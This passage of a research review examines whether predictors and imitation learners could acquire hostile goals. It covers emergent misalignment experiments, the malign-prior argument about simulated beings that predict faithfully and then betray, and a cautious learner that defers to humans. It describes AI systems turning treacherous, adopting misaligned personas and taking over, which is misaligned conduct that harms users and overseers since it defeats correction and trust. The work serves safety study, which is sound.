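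Other researchers have found the effect with many kinds of data and models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists experiments with bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tests that determine a reward. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in four model families, including GPT-4.1 and one with 397 billion parameters. The researchers asked every model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Insecure code lowered the alignment score in all four families. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

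Several results suggest that the training selects a character, or persona, the model could already represent. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites studies that found features inside models that correspond to recognizable personas and showed that these features help cause the broad misbehavior. It also cites evidence that training changes a model's whole persona more easily than it teaches a bad habit confined to one subject. Harmless data can have a similar effect. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training on outdated bird names unexpectedly changed the identity a model adopted.

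*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the effect back to the original predictor. The activations that the evaluation questions produced in the pre-trained model, before any narrow training, could predict how well aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the training schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad damage, but did not find a good one. The predictions are correlations, so they don't establish that the bad conduct was already present in the pre-trained model, but they fit the idea that narrow training draws on what the model learned from human text.

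The steering experiment with Llama supports the same conclusion. The researchers steered the misaligned model with an activation direction that represented honesty in the original model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method, and the steered model's score on an honesty test rose above the original model's. The narrow training had left the model's representation of honesty largely intact, though the model acted on it less often.

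This looks like a failure of downstream optimization. The harmful conduct seems to come from a kind of person the model learned about from text, rather than from an agent using imitation as a cover. The model took on a different character's aims from the ones the developers wanted. Cohen and Hutter discuss a more extreme case, based on a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a predictor comes to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues it by taking over the world. They reply that a network trained on people's writing should normally predict text as if a person on Earth were writing it, unless somebody deliberately starts such a story. They add that even then, a human author could describe a takeover only in outline and wouldn't know how to carry one out. The experiments weaken the first part of that reply, because a few thousand lines of bad code can change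 a model's character without any story about AI. The second part holds up better, but a malicious character can give somebody dangerous advice without a superhuman plan.

Narrow training is also an unusual test. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an argument that it is an unrealistic substitute for full training, which mixes many kinds of data. A hundred thousand ordinary documents would give a model plenty of evidence that it is not predicting a saboteur.

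### What later training leaves behind

If unused behavior fades, as Cohen and Hutter expect, more training on good examples should remove a bad persona. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. But when the researchers added instructions resembling those in the insecure-code data, the model still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the questions.

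The good examples reduced the behavior mainly on the kinds of input they covered, so inputs that resembled the insecure-code data could still bring it back. The experiment involved no agent trying to protect its goal, and far more training might have removed the rest of the behavior. But it shows that training on one kind of input can leave a tendency in place on another, whereas the comparison with pictures and music assumes the tendency will not last. This matters for an agent that would act differently only in situations that never arise in training.

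### Why current models are mild

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that imitation explains why today's language models don't behave like ruthless agents. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, he notes that random actions are extremely unlikely to produce impressive achievements, so a system that produces them must have some way of finding actions that work. He sees only two ways that succeed in practice. One is consequentialist reasoning towards the system's goals. Byrnes expects this to produce ruthlessness by default, because such a search will use any means that its objective doesn't forbid. The other is learning to imitate skilled people, who are mostly not ruthless.

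Byrnes attributes almost all of language models' abilities to imitation during pre-training, and very little to the reward training that follows. He explicitly rejects the more pessimistic view in Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. In Byrnes's view, the search inside a predictor comes overwhelmingly from imitating humans, and it brings human restraint along with human skill.

A reader objected that developers now devote a growing share of training to rewards, which should make Byrnes less certain about where the models' abilities come from. Their mildness may also have more than one source. Developers select and train released models to be agreeable assistants, and a base model can write as a ruthless character if the text calls for one. Imitation explains why ruthlessness isn't the default, since most of the people in the records aren't ruthless, but it can't fully explain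 how released models behave.

Byrnes doesn't expect the mildness to last. He argues that imitation alone can't take a system far beyond what people have already written, so developers will turn to consequentialist methods, either by changing language models or by replacing them. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To build up new science, they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. Errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, consequences would gradually replace human text as the source of all their knowledge.

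The same reader pointed out that people have built up science in this way, and their social instincts kept most of them from becoming ruthless. A sufficiently good imitator might copy the whole process, including the restraint. Byrnes replied that models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new subject, but can't imitate the learning in between in a way that carries over to subjects outside their data. If he is wrong, a predictor could go beyond the human records while its goals still came from human goals.

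### The search for an unrelated goal

No published experiment appears to have found a goal unrelated to prediction in a network trained only to predict. The learned procedures that researchers have identified in such networks fit lines to numbers, prepare for rhymes and track pieces on a chessboard, and each helps with prediction. The models in the emergent misalignment experiments did acquire harmful aims, but developers had already trained those models as assistants, and the aims resembled those of human characters.

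To identify an unrelated goal, researchers would have to find a network that gives up accuracy in many different situations, consistently in favor of the same outcome. A strange error alone would not be enough. They would also have to trace this pattern to a part of the network that compares actions by whether they lead to that outcome. Interfering with that part should then change what the network steers towards while leaving its ability to predict largely intact.

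Few experiments have looked for unrelated goals inside a predictor, and the available tools would miss many of them. Researchers looking for planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku often found no features for them, even though they knew what to look for and where it was likely to be. The kind of agent Hubinger and colleagues describe would also make no unusual errors during training. The failure to find unrelated goals is therefore better evidence against ones that regularly affect a predictor's output than against ones that have not yet had occasion to affect it.

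## Hostile hypotheses in an ideal predictor, and a learner that asks when unsure

Several replies to critics of imitation rely on limits, such as a network's fixed number of layers or the fading of parts that do no useful work. Some theorists therefore asked whether a hostile goal could get into a predictor without these limits. If it could, more computing power would not make prediction safe and might make it less safe.

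### Weighing every program

The standard model of an unlimited predictor is Solomonoff induction. Like the ideal predictor in the theorem about reward training, it considers every program that fits the data so far and favors shorter ones. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. These starting weights are called the universal prior.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever, while the other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so the predictor gives an 8/9 chance that the next digit is 0. If a 0 appears, it rules out the longer program. The real calculation includes infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

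Such a predictor could imitate a person. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes someone who will spend a year thinking in a sealed room and then give an answer. The predictor receives earlier data from a sensor and predicts the answer, so its users don't have to wait a year.

This predictor makes few mistakes over its lifetime. If a program of K bits describes the true source of the data, the predictor's total expected divergence from that source is at most K ln 2 nats, however many predictions it makes. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 693 nats. Assigning a probability of only 0.1% to what actually happens adds 6.9 nats, so the bound allows about 100 mistakes of that size. It doesn't determine when they happen, and the dispute is over whether anything could choose their timing.

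### A civilization inside a short program

Christiano argued in a November 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that an ideal predictor could contain hostile hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter named this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon had staged everything he saw.

The ordinary explanation of the sensor's data is a program that simulates our universe. It has to include the laws of physics, which may be short, but it also has to specify where in the universe the sensor is and how to read it. Christiano thought this made the program long enough that some other program reproducing the same data would be shorter.

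A universe with simple laws takes few bits to describe. Mark Xu's restatement of the argument, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off and produce complex patterns. If a program runs a universe like that for long enough, living things with preferences will probably appear in it and gradually spread.

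Eventually these beings understand their own physics. They notice that a very short program describes their universe, and infer that anyone who uses the universal prior will give that program a lot of weight. Whatever their universe outputs will affect that user's predictions. So they work out where the simplest programs might read a string of digits from their universe, such as the one cell that was switched on at the start, and take control of those places.

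The beings then look for other universes in which somebody bases important decisions on the universal prior. They pick one at random and output the data that its sensor would record. Nearly all of these guesses fail to match the sensor at the sealed room, and the predictor discards those programs. The few programs in which the beings happen to guess right survive because they match all the data so far. The beings in these programs keep predicting accurately until a prediction matters enough, and then they might replace the person's answer with a design for an AI that serves the beings' interests.

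The low odds of each step penalize the hypothesis only modestly, because the predictor counts the penalty in bits. If only one civilization in 1,000 would try the scheme, that adds about 10 bits. Christiano thought the beings could plausibly start with more than a billionth of the total weight (about 30 bits), or even a millionth (about 20 bits).

### The same data without the beings

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to find the sensor too. When the beings pick a universe and a place within it at random, they are very unlikely to pick ours, for the same reason that the ordinary explanation was long. Locating the sensor adds the same length to both hypotheses, so that length cancels out when they are compared. Cohen and Hutter consider leaving this out an outright mistake in the part of Christiano's post that starts the argument.

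The beings do narrow the choice by focusing on universes where an important decision depends on the prediction. But a program without any beings in it could sample directly from whatever distribution of important and exploitable worlds they would use. Cohen and Hutter argue that this program is much shorter, and it contains nobody with a reason to deviate later. They add that the beings, besides being intelligent, would have to be untroubled by the resources the scheme would use, its probable futility and the impossibility of ever checking whether it had worked.

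Finally, if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, we should believe that something like Descartes' demon has been feeding us our own observations. That conclusion is strange, but its strangeness doesn't show where the argument fails. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* accepts that the argument applies this broadly, and holds that it doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

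The disagreement comes down to a subtraction. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Part of the description | Bits with the beings | Bits without them |
|---|---|---|
| A simple universe where life evolves | 20 | 0 |
| A correct guess by the beings about how their world is read | 30 | 0 |
| Their decision to try the scheme | 10 | 0 |
| A definition of important, exploitable worlds | 0 | 70 |
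| The choice of our world from among these | 200 | 200 |
| The sensor's place in our world | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 560 | 570 |

With these figures, the hypothesis with the beings is 10 bits shorter, so it has 1,024 times the weight of the other, or 99.9% of the total. Its share would fall to 0.1% if the definition took 50 bits instead of 70. At 63 bits its share would be 89%, and at 57 bits it would be 11%. Changing the length of one hypothesis by less than 4% is therefore enough to change which one has more weight.

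Nobody can estimate these lengths that precisely. They also depend on the programming language, because a concept that takes 50 bits in one language might take 200 in another. Solomonoff's theory does not single out a correct language.

### Christiano's answer to Cohen

In 2021, Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* had disputed an earlier step of the argument. A program's output goes to a tape that nothing inside the simulated universe can observe. For every program that writes a 1 at some point, an equally short one writes a 0 there. Cohen concluded that beings in the simulated universe would know almost nothing about how their actions affected the output, and so couldn't control it. If they believed their universe would stop running once its predictions failed, they would also expect a deliberate error to kill them.

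Christiano conceded in the comments that his original post had been unclear, and explained the story again from the beings' point of view. They don't need to know how a program reads their universe, because they can act on many guesses at once. They could arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, run extreme physics experiments or build a quadrillion cameras. An ordinary camera on Earth is only one of the places that a program might read, and nobody built it to be easy to find, so Christiano expected beings who were trying to be read to do far better than the camera. He agreed that they couldn't tell a 0 from a 1 on the tape, but this uncertainty also halves the weight of the ordinary explanation.

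He also denied that the beings would be risking their lives. In his story, the program has not begun to output anything, and nobody is running it. Somebody is only reasoning about what the universal prior would contain, so the beings are "imagined" and not simulated. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the objection that beings inside a computable program can't use the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does, because the prior is uncomputable. But it is possible to reason about something uncomputable, as mathematicians do all the time.

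But the answer assumes that the beings have a reason to go to this trouble because of what somebody in another universe might imagine about them. Whether they do is a question of decision theory, and Christiano acknowledged that the argument fails if no beings reason that way.

The two also tried to count the bits. Cohen roughly estimated that the beings' scheme would take 18 bits for life to emerge, 18 for the output not to have begun, 40 for a good guess about how to control it, 15 for the decision to imitate other worlds' data and 5 for the later betrayal. The total is 96 bits, compared with 30 for a program that samples important worlds directly. That 66-bit gap would leave the beings with a negligible share.

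Christiano objected to the comparison because he thought a program that searches many universes for important decisions should have a simpler counterpart that searches them for signals built to be found. Cohen first guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. A difference of that size is enough to decide the question either way, and the discussion left it open. In 2025, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reported that a former sceptic now gave the argument some credence, with many reservations.

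A real network can't run a universe for billions of years between one word and the next, so the story doesn't apply to it literally. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself considers the argument possibly, but not likely, correct for the advanced systems that people will build. A version of the problem can arise without another universe. A commenter on *Formal inner alignment prospectus* (2021) imagined asking a model to predict the actions of Dr Nefarious, who knows that people will act on the prediction. If the model predicts him correctly, he can manipulate its users through what he chooses to do, so accuracy doesn't protect them. Developers can reduce the risk by having the model predict only people they trust.

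### What an agent can learn from its own parts

Jessica Taylor considered the problem from the agent's side in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017). She imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might design a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve the aliens' values.

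Taylor found the agent's position odd because the agent is computing everything the aliens think, so its own calculations already contain whatever they know about rockets. An ideal agent should be able to learn those facts directly, ignore the aliens' advice and design a safe rocket itself. Likewise, in the sealed room, an ideal predictor should be able to use whatever the beings have worked out about the person without adopting their intentions.

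She then constructed a case in which this fails. A rocket design is a string of digits, and it succeeds only if a hash function turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros. A design is treacherous if its own first digit is 1. The aliens start out knowing two successful designs, one safe and one treacherous, and they send the treacherous one.

The agent can instantly check that the design works, and can see that it is treacherous. It would have to try about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) strings to find a safe design by itself. If it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery, it will use the aliens' design.

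The example depends on the aliens having information that the agent lacks, which Taylor thought strange for an idealized agent. But she pointed out that the problem also affects logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among simple trading programs. A trader can compute a fact before the market's probabilities reflect it, and until then the fact can affect those probabilities only through the trader's bets.

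In a second post that year, Taylor gave up the general claim. She now expected even maximally efficient agents to develop hostile parts, and to use some of their resources on an immune system against them. She compared these parts to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't then catch food, and anything that could replace whales in the ocean would need defences against cancer too. Hostile parts that took over an agent would face the same problem with their own parts, so needing an immune system doesn't put the original agent at a special disadvantage.

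Two complications weaken this reassurance. The resources needed for guarding could multiply if every part has parts of its own that need guarding. Ten percent more at each of 20 levels, for example, would multiply the total by 6.7. An agent also has reason to guard only what it cares about. Taylor gave the example of an agent that runs on a real computer but whose goal concerns an idealized one. It would defend itself against errors that could occur in the ideal machine, but not against an attack that exploits faults in the real machine's memory chips. Cohen and Hutter's reassuring picture of a predictor that models only its own computation has the same gap.

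### The smallest circuit

Solomonoff induction penalizes programs for their length but not their running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for any length of time. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano considered measuring size by computation instead. He used Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that combine ones and zeros, with a gate for every operation. He asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts a person's behavior to some level of accuracy could contain an inner optimizer with its own goal.

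He suspected not. An optimizer that predicts well only because prediction serves its goal has to work out, each time, whether it should predict well. A circuit that skips this reasoning and just predicts well would be smaller and could never do otherwise. Cohen and Hutter's later claim that training would replace an idle agent with a fixed connection rests on a similar idea, but training makes only gradual changes, so it may not remove all the waste that the smallest circuit lacks by definition.

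Proving it is much harder. The obvious method is to show how to remove the optimizer from any circuit that contains one. This may fail because the optimizer's reasoning could be mixed with the useful computation, or even scrambled by cryptography, so that no efficient procedure could separate them. A smaller circuit might exist even if nobody could construct it from the larger one, so a proof would have to show that it exists without building it. The terms "optimizer" and "problem" also lack exact definitions.

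A review attached to *Open question* credits it with the distinction between upstream and downstream optimizers, and with prompting a post that offers "a promising framework for a negative answer", meaning that the smallest circuit might contain an optimizer. Christiano didn't think the answer would matter much in itself, because realistic training methods also favor short descriptions. For example, many networks use the same parameters in several places, which shortens the description without reducing the computation.

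### Acting only where the models agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) tried to make hostile hypotheses harmless instead of proving them rare. Their learner starts with a list of candidate models of one person, each with a weight. Whenever it sees the person act, it raises the weights of the models that gave the action a high probability and lowers the weights of the others.

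The learner then selects a group of top models. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The learner takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the person to choose.

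For example, three models of the person making a sandwich might have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α is 0.05, all three are top models.

| Action | Model A (60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter the bread | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Reach for the cheese | 25% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Pause | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Lock the kitchen door | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
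| Ask the person | – | – | – | 15% |

A predictor that averaged the models by weight would lock the door 1% of the time, but this learner never locks it because two of its models give that action zero probability.

Now suppose model C is hostile. Its predictions have matched model A's for months, but at a critical moment it gives locking the door a probability of 100%. Models A and B give that action zero, and C gives zero to everything else, so the minimum for every action is zero and the learner is certain to ask. The person butters the bread, and C loses all its weight because it gave that action zero probability. A hostile model can therefore make the learner ask a question, but the learner won't take an action unless every top model gives it some probability.

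The method therefore depends on the true model being in the top group. If it is, the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. The person chooses whenever the learner asks, so an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the person's own probability of choosing it, where θ is the probability of asking. If model A is the true one, for example, a pause happens 5.75% of the time (5% + 0.15 × 5%) instead of 5%. These factors multiply over a long run, so the learner's behavior stays close to the person's only if the learner asks less and less often.

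### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved that it does. If w is the starting weight of the true model, m is the number of possible actions and θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ m α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

The sum covers infinitely many steps but has a finite expected value, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, though the learner may never stop asking completely. They also proved that the true model stays in the top group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1% and α is 0.01%, that probability is at least 99%.

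Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a failure. These results hold without restarts, and for a person whose behavior depends on everything that has happened so far. They also cover situations that the first records never included, where a bound on average divergence gives no protection. The models' predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations, and the learner asks when they do.

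The theorem most relevant to safety shows that, as long as the true model stays in the top group, the probability of a bad event under the learner approaches zero as its probability under the person does. The bound shrinks extremely slowly, though. With four actions, 1,000 steps and the values of w and α above, it doesn't rule anything out until the event's probability under the person falls below about one in 10^(9,000,000). The guarantee is far stronger for an action the person would never take, because the true model gives that action zero probability and the learner's minimum is therefore zero too.

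In practice the learner may do much better than the bounds. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million candidate models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 queries per run, and no client ever quit. Clients want a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the learner asked at about 4% of the steps where it had a decision to make. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of θₜ³ in this example is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to be useful in practice.

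The simulation also shows a drawback of caution. At step 1,000, the true probability of a particular recommendation for one client was 22%. The top models' estimates ranged from 11% to 44%, so the learner used 11% and left the rest to the agent.

The theorems require one of the candidate models to match the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues describe this as infeasible in many real settings, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. Lowering α makes the true model less likely to drop out, but a tenfold reduction makes the limit on questions a thousand times larger. The results about events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whether the learner or the person chose it. The theorems limit the number of questions, not the computing time. Restricting the candidates to fast programs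 makes the learner computable, but it would still have to weigh an enormous number of them.

### How many questions the learner needs

Cohen presented the work in a February 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He described it as a limit on what a hidden optimizer could accomplish and a starting point for practical methods. Christiano's main objection in the comments was about how many questions the learner would ask.

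He imagined a million candidate models, only one of them correct, and a million dangerous decisions. On every decision but one, a different wrong model disagrees with the rest. On the remaining decision, all the wrong models agree on a catastrophe. The learner has no way to identify that decision in advance, so it has to ask every time. In general, the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a model of a human might be smaller than 2^(−10^14), which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

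Cohen agreed that the worst case was at least that bad, but found it unrealistic. Most wrong models are wrong in ordinary ways, and a single paragraph of the person's writing would eliminate a large fraction of them. If every question halved the candidates, 20 questions would narrow a million models to about one. After that, the weight of treacherous models relative to the correct one is what matters.

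Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for yes-or-no decisions and models that never express uncertainty. Suppose the hostile models have a combined starting weight of at most H, and the correct model has a starting weight of at least w. The learner acts if one answer leads the other by more than H in weight, or if no remaining model supports the other answer. Otherwise it asks. Hostile models don't have enough weight to change a decision with a margin larger than H, and the number of questions is roughly log(1/H) + H/w.

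Christiano and Cohen had been arguing over the ratio H/w for the universal prior. If hostile models have a 10-bit advantage over the correct one, an ordinary predictor gives them 99.9% of the weight and follows them when they deviate. Under the same conditions, Kosoy's learner asks about 1,000 extra questions instead of following them. Christiano expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio for people who behave partly at random, which would make it about a million. But he also thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more, in which case no feasible number of questions would be enough.

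He also argued that efficient methods such as neural networks seem to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so running many could multiply the computation needed for every prediction. He added that it may be dangerous for a machine to stop and ask, particularly if many machines become unsure at once. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily it learns. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and others in which an imitator deferred to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed, and was more robust as a result. However, that experiment allowed restarts, and networks trained on the same data may share a mistake.

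### Proposals that build on the learner

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* showed how reward training can exploit a predictor's uncertainty. It ends with a theoretical remedy based on the learner that asks when unsure. Designers would penalize a network for departing from this more cautious imitator instead of from an ordinary predictor. As long as the true model is in its top group, the cautious imitator gives zero probability to things the person would never do, so the penalty for doing them would be infinite. The paper's slogan is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The remedy has the same assumptions and computing demands as the learner.

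*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) follows Cohen's general direction but doubts that imitation with huge neural networks is safe by default. It proposes training a network from scratch to imitate one particular person, with recordings of the person's brain activity and other biometric data as extra input. The extra data are meant to remove the reason for a hidden problem-solver to develop. Yudkowsky had argued that predicting somebody from the outside can take more ability than being that person. If the network receives data on most of the person's brain activity, the prediction becomes nearly deterministic, and predicting the person takes no more ability than simulating them.

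Too much data would spoil the training, because the network could read off a choice the person had just made. The proposal is therefore to supply older and older brain recordings as training goes on, so that the network has to continue the person's thinking by itself. Under this proposal, the network should not start from a large language model, so that a failed attempt would at least not be much smarter than the person. The biggest obstacle identified is that the network also has to predict anything that affects the person but is missing from the recordings, such as what a visitor is about to say. The training would need a very carefully controlled environment, and the resulting imitator would probably be less capable than a model trained by reward with the same amount of compute.
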